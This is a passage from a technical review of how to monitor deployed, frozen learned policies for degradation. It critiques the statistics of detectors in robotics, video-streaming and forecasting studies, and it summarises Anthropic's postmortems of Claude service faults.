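AUROC compares scores with each other, while an alarm depends on whether a score exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a healthy lander's score is about 1 at most steps but briefly reaches 10 at touchdown, and a fault raises the score to 2 at every step before touchdown. The faulty lander scores higher than the healthy one at almost every step, so the AUROC is close to 1. But if the threshold is set at 10 to avoid false alarms at touchdown, the fault triggers no alarm before the lander touches down.

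In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's threshold was the highest score on held-out healthy data, so a single unusual step could set it very high. Most other detectors used a high percentile of the healthy scores, which some healthy steps exceed by definition. These detectors were therefore more likely to raise an early alarm, whether or not their scores had responded to the change.

CUSUM detected the change tied to the main engine fastest, with an average delay of 146 steps. Its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms probably had little to do with the change. If 1% of healthy steps exceed a threshold at random, the average delay in this benchmark is about 96 steps even when nothing has changed. The 49-step average delay for time-window features is more convincing because that detector also ranked well. Delays can show which detector is faster only when false-alarm rates are equal.

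Nasvytis and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They combined DEXTER and PEDM each with CUSUM and aimed for false alarms in 1% of healthy episodes. On CartPole, PEDM detected all five severe faults within three steps on average. On Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five severe faults, but for three of these four the alarm took more than 190 steps, in episodes of about 200. Accumulating the scores therefore doesn't always produce a timely alarm. An operator should choose a detector by its delay on realistic faults, with a threshold calibrated on whole healthy episodes.

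### Bipredictability

*The Informational Cost of Agency* proposes a single number for how closely a policy's observations and actions are linked to their outcomes. Wael Hafez, Cameron Reid and Amir Nazeri, who wrote the paper, work at Semarx Research LLC, a company in Alexandria, Virginia. They call the number *bipredictability*:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

Here $S$ is the state, $A$ the action and $S'$ the next state. The *entropy* $H$ measures how uncertain a quantity is. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much knowing the state and action together reduces uncertainty about the next state.

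$P$ can't exceed 0.5, because two quantities can't share more information than either contains. So $I$ is at most $H(S')$, and it is also at most $H(S,A)$, which is never more than $H(S)+H(A)$. Adding the two limits gives

$$2I\le H(S)+H(A)+H(S')$$

and dividing by twice the right-hand side gives $P\le 0.5$.

Healthy policies in HalfCheetah had an average $P$ of 0.33. The researchers say $P$ is below 0.5 because the policy chooses its actions in response to what it observes. The estimation method may also contribute. They sort each reading into three bins and calculate $P$ from windows of 300 steps. If nearly every combination of bins occurs only once in a window, all three entropies and the mutual information are about $\log_2 300$, and the estimate is about 1/3 even for random data. $P$ could still be a useful alarm signal, since an alarm only requires a departure from the usual value.

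The model-free monitor tracks $P$ and three related quantities: the uncertainty about the next state given the state and action, the uncertainty in the reverse direction, and the difference between the two. It learns their normal ranges from 14 healthy episodes, then raises an alarm when any of the four deviates by more than three standard deviations.

The researchers tested each of 21 frozen policies under eight changes, for 168 trials. The changes were noise in the actions or observations, force impulses of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso, and 10% stronger gravity.

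| Signal | Changes detected | Median delay in windows |
|---|---|---|
| All four quantities together | 89.3% | 42 |
| $P$ alone | 73.2% | 74 |
| Each of the other three alone | 69.0% to 70.8% | 67 to 75 |
| Average reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A new window starts every 50 steps and an episode has 1,000 steps, so the combined monitor took about two episodes to detect the degradation and the reward monitor took about nine. The reward monitor's delay was 4.4 times as long.

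The comparison did not match false-alarm rates. Four signals have more chances than one to cross a limit by accident, and the researchers report no false-alarm test on separate healthy runs. Each trial continues for about 36 episodes after the change, or 120 non-overlapping windows. If the window values are independent and normally distributed, a rough calculation suggests that a single healthy signal would cross the three-standard-deviation limit at least once in 28% of trials. For four signals, the figure is between 28% and 73%, depending on how closely they move together. Some of the detections, including those by the reward monitor, may therefore be false alarms.

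Comparing each quantity with reward separately is fairer, and the result of that comparison depended on the training algorithm. For policies trained with SAC, the changes affected each quantity clearly more than they affected reward. For policies trained with PPO, each quantity was about as sensitive as reward, and the advantage came from combining four of them.

The reward monitor was also a weak baseline. It used a plain average over 300 steps, so HalfCheetah's normal variation within an episode could hide a small drop in reward. Nobody seems to have compared bipredictability with Greenberg and Mannor's covariance-weighted tests.

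### When a change does no harm

The main objection to all these monitors is that they detect change, while an operator usually wants to know about degradation. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a sensible warning system should ignore benign shifts because they require no intervention. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of shift detection for classifiers, notes that data change constantly in practice, often harmlessly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives an example from a dataset on adult incomes. A detector without access to the correct answers would register a large shift in the inputs, but the classifier's accuracy improved.

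The same doubt applies to bipredictability. The paper describes all 168 trials as cases of degraded coupling between policy and environment, but it doesn't report how far each change lowered the return. Noise equal to 1% of the actions may have barely lowered it, in which case a reward monitor was right not to raise an alarm.

Supporters of early warning can reply that some needless alarms are acceptable if they help avoid an accident. A reward monitor can't respond until performance has fallen, which may be too late if the first sign of trouble is a robot falling on someone. Danesh and Fern had early warning in mind, and every fault in their benchmark did reduce performance.

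This reply is convincing when a failure is dangerous and harmless changes are rare, but harmless changes may be common in a busy warehouse. If new floors, loads and weather cause one harmless change a day, and a real fault occurs every two months, even a perfect change detector would raise about 60 needless alarms for each useful one. The staff would probably start to ignore it.

A sensible compromise is to treat the alarm as a reason to check performance. *Failing Loudly* suggests a similar check for classifiers, in which someone obtains correct answers for the inputs that look least familiar and sees how many the model gets wrong. For the parcel robot, the alarm could start a new e-process on the returns to check whether they have fallen, and a person could watch the robot in the meantime.

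A simpler check compares success rates before and after the alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy over 1,280 cases drops by more than 4.8 percentage points, which would happen by chance at most 5% of the time. For one day's 200 delivery trips, the same formula gives a threshold of about 12 points, so a day of data could confirm only a large drop in on-time arrivals.

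The operator should also run a reward monitor continuously, because performance can fall while states and actions look normal. If a supplier switches to weaker boxes, the robot may damage more parcels even though its joints move exactly as before.

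## Trials with robot manipulation policies

Simulators only roughly reproduce friction, soft materials and camera images, so trials on physical robot arms are a valuable check on monitors that work in simulation. Most of the policies in these trials learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from a reward. These policies are not updated during use, so the results are relevant to frozen policies in general, although a policy trained by trial and error has seen more of its own mistakes and may fail differently. The monitors mostly predict whether the current run will fail, so a single alarm is not evidence of a lasting decline.

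### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Most of these monitors set their alarm threshold by *conformal calibration*, which needs only recordings of successful runs. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Record $M$ successful runs.
2. Calculate the monitor's score at every decision and keep the highest score from each run.
3. Choose a permitted false-alarm probability $\delta$. Sort the $M$ highest scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$.
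4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same process as the earlier $M$, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $M+1$ runs. The probability of a false alarm during the run is therefore at most $\delta$. With 50 earlier runs and $\delta=10\%$, the threshold is the 46th smallest of their highest scores, and a new run exceeds it with probability at most 5/51, or 9.8%. Using only the highest score from each run accounts for the many checks within it, much as BFAR does by keeping the smallest p-value.

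The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. If the lighting changes and successful runs start to score higher, any share of them could exceed the threshold. The guarantee also sets no minimum on how many failures the monitor detects, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Like the guarantee for the barrier-certificate monitor, it applies to each run separately, so false alarms add up over a day's work.

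Small calibration sets cause further problems. The threshold is finite only with at least nine successful runs for $\delta=10\%$, or 99 for $\delta=1\%$. Even then, the false-alarm rate stays within $\delta$ only on average over possible calibration sets. With ten runs and $\delta=10\%$, the monitor's true false-alarm rate has an 11% chance of exceeding 20%. With 50 runs, the chance is 2%.

Scores often start low and rise during a run, so a constant threshold can be too lenient at the beginning. A *conformal band* solves this with a threshold that changes over time. Engineers use some of the successful runs to calculate an average score curve and the others to determine how far above that curve to set the threshold. The band keeps the same guarantee, but splitting the runs leaves fewer for each calculation.

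### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor for vision-language-action models in which a small neural network converts the activations of the policy's last layer into a failure score. The researchers train the network on successful and failed runs of several tasks, labelled only by outcome, and test it on both those tasks and others. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond per decision.

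In simulation, a run usually stops when the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector that measures only elapsed time could therefore seem accurate. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* shows that, on one set of simulated tasks, elapsed time alone would catch every failure while flagging only 10% of successes. *SAFE* avoids this problem on the LIBERO tasks by comparing runs only up to the length of the shortest run of each task. On the physical robot, it gives all runs of a task the same length.

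The physical trials used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a door, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and kept three tasks out of training. The table gives the AUROC of the simpler of their two networks, averaged over different choices of held-out tasks.

| Setting | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
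| Simulation, average of four benchmarks | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Physical arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

On the physical arm, the monitor did better than every alternative tested, but its score of 0.64 on new tasks is weak. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of successes would catch about 62% of failures on familiar tasks and 22% on new ones. If the policy failed in 5% of runs, about one alarm in four would be correct on familiar tasks and one in ten on new ones.

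The drop probably occurred because real failures are more varied. In one simulated benchmark, the policy tended to fail in the same way across tasks, with unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view. The activations of failing runs clustered together. The researchers found no such cluster on the physical arm and suggest that the failures there had less in common.

False alarms also exceeded the permitted rate on three of the five benchmarks, including the physical one. This is unsurprising because the researchers calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to new ones.

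To measure lead time, annotators watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. Many alarms came before that moment. With one simulated policy, the monitor predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. These alarms probably reflect a hard task or an awkward starting position, since the robot has hardly had time to make a mistake. In the two failed physical runs the researchers illustrate, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

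Unlike the model-free monitor defined earlier, this monitor needs access to the inside of the policy, which a supplier may refuse, and recorded failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

### Predicting failure without examples of it

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no recorded failures. It learns from successful runs and combines two signals.

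The first signal measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. The policy's own image encoder compresses each observation $O_t$ into a list of numbers, and two further networks process that list. One network, $g$, has fixed random weights. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce its output on successful runs. The score is the difference between them:

$$s(O_t)=\lVert f_\theta(O_t)-g(O_t)\rVert$$

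It tends to be small for familiar observations and larger for new ones, where $f_\theta$ had no chance to learn the right output.

The second signal measures the policy's uncertainty about what to do. The policies in these trials choose actions partly at random, so the monitor can ask for many possible plans from the same observation. It sorts the planned positions for each future step into small cells and calculates the entropy

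$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans in cell $c$. A simple variance would be misleading here. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their variance is large, but the entropy is only one bit because every plan belongs to one of two clear options. If 32 plans all fall in different cells, the entropy is five bits.

FIPER adds up each signal over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. This avoids alarms for many harmless changes, such as an unfamiliar object that triggers only the observation signal. In the main comparison, the observation signal alone flagged 55% of successful runs, the action signal alone 44%, and the combination 35%.

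Römer and colleagues ran trials on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, and changed the objects and starting positions to provoke failures. In the rope task, they sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis. The twist wasn't visible in the first image, but it made the rope spring back after the robot laid it down. The alarm time in the table is the average for detected failures, as a percentage of the maximum run length.

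| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push blocks into matching boxes (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Put a block on a target area (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Push a T-shaped object into place (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (physical) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Push a chair under a table (physical) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

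The results on physical robots look best, but they come from few runs. The rope task had only ten failures, and detecting all ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results across these same tasks, both for FIPER and for the methods compared with it. Performance on a new task may therefore be lower.

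The type of threshold matters a lot. The one used in the previous table is set separately for each moment of a run, without adjusting for the number of moments, so it has no guarantee. The next table compares its results with those of the two conformal thresholds, averaged over the five tasks.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each moment, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
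| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |

Even the conformal thresholds flagged more successful runs than intended, but many of the test runs took place under changed conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over permitted false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. They suggest that more calibration runs would help, as would using different runs to train and to calibrate the monitor.

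An alarm at 30% of the run may have left less than the remaining 70% for a rescue, because nobody marked when each failure became unavoidable. A monitor that raises many false alarms will also raise some early alarms in failing runs by luck. At a 35% false-alarm rate, a robot that completed 200 mostly successful runs a day would stop about 70 times. That rate could be acceptable in surgery, where Römer and colleagues think early warning may justify more false alarms, but it would hardly be acceptable in a warehouse.

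FIPER needs less data than the monitor in *SAFE* but more from the policy while it runs. It uses the encoder's output and requires the policy to generate between 30 and 256 plans per decision. An operator with only a log of states and actions could use neither monitor.

### Checking consistency and progress

The consistency and progress checks in the 2026 thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also appear in Sentinel, a 2024 monitor by Agia and colleagues. Researchers have since tested Sentinel's consistency score, STAC, on other robots.

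Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out eight, its next plan also covers the remaining eight. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how much they differ from the previous set on the movements both cover. Repeated large differences suggest that the policy is uncertain about what to do.

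A policy's plans can also change for a good reason. Just before an obstacle, half the plans may go left and half right, but once the arm has moved slightly left, nearly all of them go left. Römer and colleagues found that STAC treated such decisions as uncertainty. In their comparison, it caught 52% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of successes on average, but when the task was pushing the chair, it caught every failure and wrongly flagged 25% of successes.

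The tests in *SAFE* used only ten sampled plans, compared with 256 in the original work, because large models are slow to produce many plans. On new simulated tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.85 depending on the policy and benchmark. On the physical arm, the researchers could sample only one plan per decision, and this reduced version scored 0.38 on new tasks, which is worse than guessing. This result is weak evidence of how the full version would perform on the arm.

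Consistency checks can't detect a policy that is confidently wrong, such as one that smoothly puts the wrong object in the box. The progress check can, because it uses a vision-language model to judge from camera images whether the task is advancing. It can run entirely outside the policy, so it comes closer to being an independent check than the other signals here. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and detect an error only after it has happened. That is a serious drawback if the arm might hit someone, but less so if the worst outcome is a badly packed parcel.

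### Training the monitor for changed conditions

A shift in conditions can degrade the monitor as well as the policy. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare a monitor like the one in *SAFE* for such shifts. They add distracting objects to the scene, reword the instructions, or do both, and let the frozen policy attempt the task again. They then train and calibrate the monitor on the new runs together with the original ones.

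The monitor was also tested under other changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect monitor scores 1. Each figure is an average over permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Policy | Alarm in every run | Original data only | With changed conditions |
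|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| $\pi_0$, physical arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, physical arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra data helped in every setting, but both monitors performed poorly for $\pi_0$ on the physical arm. At a permitted rate of 10%, the extra data raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.30, which corresponds roughly to catching a fifth of failures instead of a tenth. A device that raised an alarm in every run would be useless in practice, but it would have scored higher than either monitor because its F1 score is high when failures are common, as they were here.

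For this policy, most of the improvement came from training on the changed runs. When Rajaprakash and colleagues used those runs only for calibration, F1 rose only from 0.41 to 0.45. A better threshold can't help much if the scores of failing and successful runs overlap.

As with domain randomisation, the approach's weakness is that someone has to guess which changes will occur. Adding more kinds of change didn't solve this, as a broad mixture generally worked less well in further simulations than distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under an arbitrary shift.

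### A monitor that learns after each run

The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* keeps learning while the policy stays frozen. After each run, someone records whether the robot succeeded, and the monitor recalculates only the weights $\theta$ of its last layer. Leaving out a small term for numerical stability, the new weights minimise

$$\sum_{k}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\bigl(y_k-\theta^\top z_c\bigr)^2+a\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

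Here $e$ is the latest run, and $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. The vector $z_c$ holds the monitor's features at decision $c$, and $n_k$ is the number of decisions in run $k$. The last term keeps the weights close to the original ones, $\bar\theta$, until enough outcomes have arrived. With $\rho=0.999$, a run loses half its influence after about 690 more runs.

The alarm threshold $\tau$ changes only after successes, because an alarm can be false only in a successful run:

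$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+0.05\,\bigl(\mathbf 1[\text{alarm}]-0.1\bigr)$$

A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten triggers an alarm. Over $N$ successes, the false-alarm rate stays within $21/N$ of 10%, whatever shift occurs. This margin is about two percentage points for 1,000 successes, but for 100 it is 21 points, which is too wide to be useful.

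The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of physical SO-101 arms and switched to another task or policy version without signalling the change to the monitor. The table gives the AUROC after the switch, comparing only runs of the same task. The monitor in the third column received the time of the switch and restarted from scratch.

| Policy | Fixed monitor | Restarted at the switch | Learning monitor |
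|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The learning and fixed monitors both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the fixed one 0.51. Before any switch, learning reduced the score from 0.62 to 0.56, presumably because a few new outcomes added more noise than information.

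These switches resemble a software update more than wear, because each one also changed the policy's weights. The simulated tests, on four sets of tasks, are closer to wear because the researchers reduced the friction of the gripper's fingers or weakened the arm's movements. The learning monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.012 lower to 0.046 higher than the fixed monitor's, so the benefit for this kind of fault is small and uncertain.

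False-alarm rates in simulation were 8% to 9% overall, close to the 10% target, but reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The physical data can't confirm these rates, because only five runs were available to set each threshold. The method also depends on correct outcome labels. When the researchers reversed a fifth of the labels, the AUROC fell on all five simulated test sets and on the physical data.

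### Whether a learning monitor can hide a slow decline

A monitor that adapts might come to treat slow decline as normal. Updating the last layer carries little of this risk, because a failed run still counts as a failure however common failures become. The threshold is more vulnerable because it depends on the scores of successful runs. A worn gripper may fumble a part, recover and finish the task, which counts as a success. If the scores of such runs rise, the threshold rises too.

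Suppose the highest scores of healthy successful runs average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a threshold of 0.43 flags 10% of them. Wear then raises the average by 0.001 per run. After 200 runs, a fixed threshold would flag 76% of successful runs, which would prompt an investigation. The adjustable threshold rises with the scores and flags only about 12%. This reduces false alarms about failure, but it also removes an early sign of wear.

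The tests in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* used only abrupt changes, so nobody knows how the monitor would behave as a gripper wore out over months. An operator could record the monitor's threshold and investigate if it rises steadily.

The operator should also compare the outcomes with a fixed baseline, so that gradual wear can't change what counts as normal. This takes almost no extra work because the learning monitor already needs a label for every run. In one set of simulated tasks, slippery fingers raised the failure rate from 12% to 38%. With the best stake, an e-process that tests whether the success rate is still at least 88% would need roughly 14 runs to detect this increase if the fingers were slippery from the start.

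## Evidence from systems in operation

A live service can supply years of data from thousands of users, while robot trials usually cover a few hundred runs. But little of the data from live services is public, and nobody seems to have published results from using a reward monitor on a frozen reinforcement-learning policy in one. The ride-matching and code-completion systems that Behdin and colleagues describe keep learning, so they aren't evidence of how a frozen policy's performance changes over time. The best available evidence comes from a video-streaming trial, two incident reports about a language model, and experiments that replay recorded data.

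### A simulator-trained policy with real viewers

Stanford researchers run Puffer, a free website that streams live television in the United States. Its software sends video in pieces of about two seconds and chooses among ten quality levels for each piece. Higher-quality pieces are larger and take longer to arrive. The viewer's browser buffers up to 15 seconds of video, and the picture stalls if the buffer empties.

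Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, randomly assigned viewing sessions to different methods of choosing video quality, without telling viewers which one they had. Pensieve is a reinforcement-learning policy trained in simulation on recorded network speeds. Another method is a simple rule based on how full the buffer is. A third, Fugu, uses a neural network to predict how long each piece of video will take to arrive and a conventional planner to choose the quality. The main experiment compared five methods over 13.1 years of viewing time in 2019. The table gives results for the three described here, with picture quality measured by similarity to the original video.

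| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve had beaten the buffer rule in its developers' own tests. On Puffer, it stalled slightly less than the buffer rule, but the difference was within the margin of error. Its picture quality was worse, partly because it optimizes for a high data rate, which doesn't always give a better picture. Training it on network speeds recorded on Puffer helped, but it still did significantly worse than the buffer rule.

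Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, noticed that slow connections are rare in the training data, so a policy trains little on the conditions that cause most stalls. They trained a policy called Gelato in simulation on a more balanced mixture of connections. It ran on Puffer for over a year without retraining, stalled 78% less than Fugu, and delivered better picture quality.

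This success didn't carry over to other places. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller et al., 2025) tested two policies from the same project, Maguro and Unagi, by streaming video from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai to 11,156 paid participants. Both policies stall less than Fugu on Puffer, but in these tests they stalled nearly four times as much as Fugu. The buffer rule matched Fugu on stalls. The tests covered only 510 hours of viewing, 20 of them from Mumbai, so the regional figures are rough, but the overall gap is too large to dismiss.

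These policies lost performance as soon as they were deployed, before any gradual drift. Reference data therefore needs to come from the deployment site itself, not from a simulator or another site. A monitor calibrated on Puffer would probably have raised an alarm in São Paulo on the first day. That alarm would help an operator decide whether to deploy, but it couldn't show whether the policy later got worse.

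### How well frozen models aged

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's predictor every day on data from the previous 14 days. To see whether this helped, they randomly assigned sessions to the current version or to frozen versions from February, March, April and May 2019. They found no benefit from daily retraining, even compared with versions many months old.

The retraining test could have missed moderate losses. Only 4% of streams on Puffer stall at all, so average stall times are very noisy. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of viewing time to reliably distinguish two methods whose true performance differs by 15%. The retraining test had 10.7 years of viewing time for five versions, or about two years each. Puffer had about 60 viewers at any moment, so a monitor that used every stream on the site would take 12 days to collect two years of viewing.

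In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) examined almost 900 days of Puffer data. Daily retraining reduced stall time by only 4.2% on average compared with a version that was never retrained. In some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the frozen one, and in others twice as much. They blame the random choice of training data, which consists mostly of ordinary sessions that the model already handles well.

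Memento keeps unusual samples and discards those that have many close neighbours. It retrains the model only when the stored samples cover noticeably more kinds of situation than before. Over nine months, Memento retrained seven times. Video stalled 14% less with its model than with the frozen one, but picture quality was 0.13% lower. Memento's retraining trigger responds to new kinds of data and doesn't check whether performance has fallen. Memento also uses the model's predictions to compare samples, so it isn't model-free.

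This evidence weakens the case for retraining on a fixed schedule, but it concerns a predictor trained on recorded examples, and the predictor's errors affect a planner's choices only indirectly. A reinforcement-learning policy that controls a machine could degrade much faster as the machine's parts wear.

### When dissatisfied users leave

By February 2025, the February 2019 version of Fugu stalled about 50% less than it had at launch, although nobody had retrained it. Hoffman and colleagues think viewers with poor connections stopped using Puffer, leaving an audience that was easier to serve. Faster home internet could also explain some of the improvement.

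A monitor can miss degradation when the mix of viewers changes. In an invented example, viewers with good connections account for 90% of viewing time and stall 0.05% of the time, while viewers with poor connections account for 10% and stall 1% of the time. The average is 0.145%. If half the second group leaves, the average falls to 0.10%, although nobody's service has improved. If stalls then become 20% more common for everyone who remains, the average rises only to 0.12%, which is still below where it started, so a monitor that compares current stalls with the original reference data raises no alarm.

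Tracking each type of connection separately would help, but random assignment, as on Puffer, is more reliable. An operator could assign a small share of sessions to a simple rule and compare it with the policy over the same period. If both get worse, the network has probably deteriorated. If only the policy gets worse, the operator knows that something is wrong and that the simple rule now performs relatively better. The drawback is that some users get the simple rule even when the policy is working well.

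### Faults around an unchanged model

The software and hardware that run a model can also degrade its performance. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how this happened to the company's language model, Claude. The case shows how hard such faults can be to notice in a large service, although Claude is not a control policy with a measured reward.

| Fault | Versions of Claude | Began | Fix or rollback |
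|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting produced out-of-place characters, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

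The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

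Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the problem looked like random inconsistency. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

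A fault like the first one is very hard to detect in an average over all requests. Suppose that Claude normally fails 10% of requests and that a misrouted request fails 30% of the time (both figures are invented). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. A single test with a 5% false-alarm probability would need about 300,000 scored requests to detect this rise with 90% power. Testing the affected servers separately would take only about 35 requests. Even with a stricter threshold to allow for testing 100 groups of servers, each group would need fewer than 100 requests. Obtaining the scores is the hard part, because the operator doesn't automatically know whether an answer was good.

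Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and deciding to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. They reversed this on 7 April, after users said that they preferred better answers.
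- On 26 March, they introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. They fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, they added an instruction to write more briefly, which reduced the quality of its code. They removed it on 20 April.

The first change was a misjudged trade-off rather than a bug. Internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, and the company misjudged which of these its users valued more. A monitor whose reward made the same trade-off would have counted the change as an improvement. The second change passed code reviews and automated tests because its bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The third passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, revealed a 3%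 drop on one test.

In both years, Anthropic relied heavily on users' reports to find the problem. An operator can shorten the search by recording every change to the surrounding software and comparing performance just before and after each one. For the parcel robot, these changes include updates to the motor drivers and the software that reads its sensors, even if the policy stays the same.

### Alarms in every run

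In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) replayed recorded data on weather, road traffic, electricity use and electrical transformers. Three frozen forecasting models predicted each stream, and a small program called an adapter kept learning to correct their forecasts. A monitor tracked the adapter's errors and, when it raised an alarm, automatically made the adapter adjust faster.

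The monitor compares each new error score with those from the previous 250 steps and converts its rank into a p-value $p$, which is small if the score is unusually high. It runs 19 betting strategies, each starting with one unit of money. At every step, strategy $k$ multiplies its wealth by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_k}{p^{\,1-\varepsilon_k}}$$

where the constant $\varepsilon_k$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 across the strategies. With $\varepsilon_k=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies that strategy's wealth by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. The monitor raises an alarm when the strategies' average wealth reaches 20, and then starts again from 1.

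This monitor has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a run if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the scores had been exchangeable here, alarms would be expected in at most about seven of the 135 runs. All 135 runs had alarms, with 18 to 1,340 in each.

The scores were not exchangeable because high errors tended to follow high errors. This kind of dependence makes clusters of low p-values common, and three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the wealth of the strategy with $\varepsilon_k=0.5$ by 125. The test design caused some of the dependence, because the models forecast the next 96 values at every step, so two consecutive forecasts covered 95 of the same values.

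Han and Qu ran two checks to find the cause. They first fed the monitor independent random scores, and at most one run in 60 had an alarm, so the program itself worked. They then ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, and all 60 runs had alarms. The adapter and the monitor's response to alarms could therefore break the assumption without any change in the data. The recorded streams may also have contained real changes, so some of the alarms in the 135 runs may have been correct.

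Replacing the monitor with e-detectors, which restart the evidence at every step, didn't help. They also raised alarms in all 135 runs at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, because they used the same p-values and therefore relied on the same assumption. Raising the threshold delays an alarm only briefly when the evidence keeps growing. If it grows by 10% per step, going from 1,000 to 100,000 takes only about 48 more steps.

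The result doesn't rule out e-detectors for the parcel robot, because testing its average return against a fixed baseline doesn't require exchangeable returns. But an operator should check the baseline by running the monitor on a long record of healthy operation that wasn't used to calibrate it. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who reports such a guarantee also publish the number of alarms on clean data.

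#### How the response did damage

Each alarm increased the adapter's readiness to change tenfold and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. The increase was set to fade over 50 steps, but during a difficult period in the weather data, alarms came every five to ten steps, so it never had time to fade. For one forecasting model, the largest error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two models, the adapter's errors grew out of control in all six runs.

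The partial reset could cause this failure by itself, but the faster adjustment never did. The failure also required immediate feedback. When the correct values arrived 96 steps late, none of the nine runs failed this way, though their final errors were still higher than without the monitor.

The automatic response also failed to speed up recovery as intended. On artificial data with known change points, the adapter took 7% to 34% longer to recover with it than without it.

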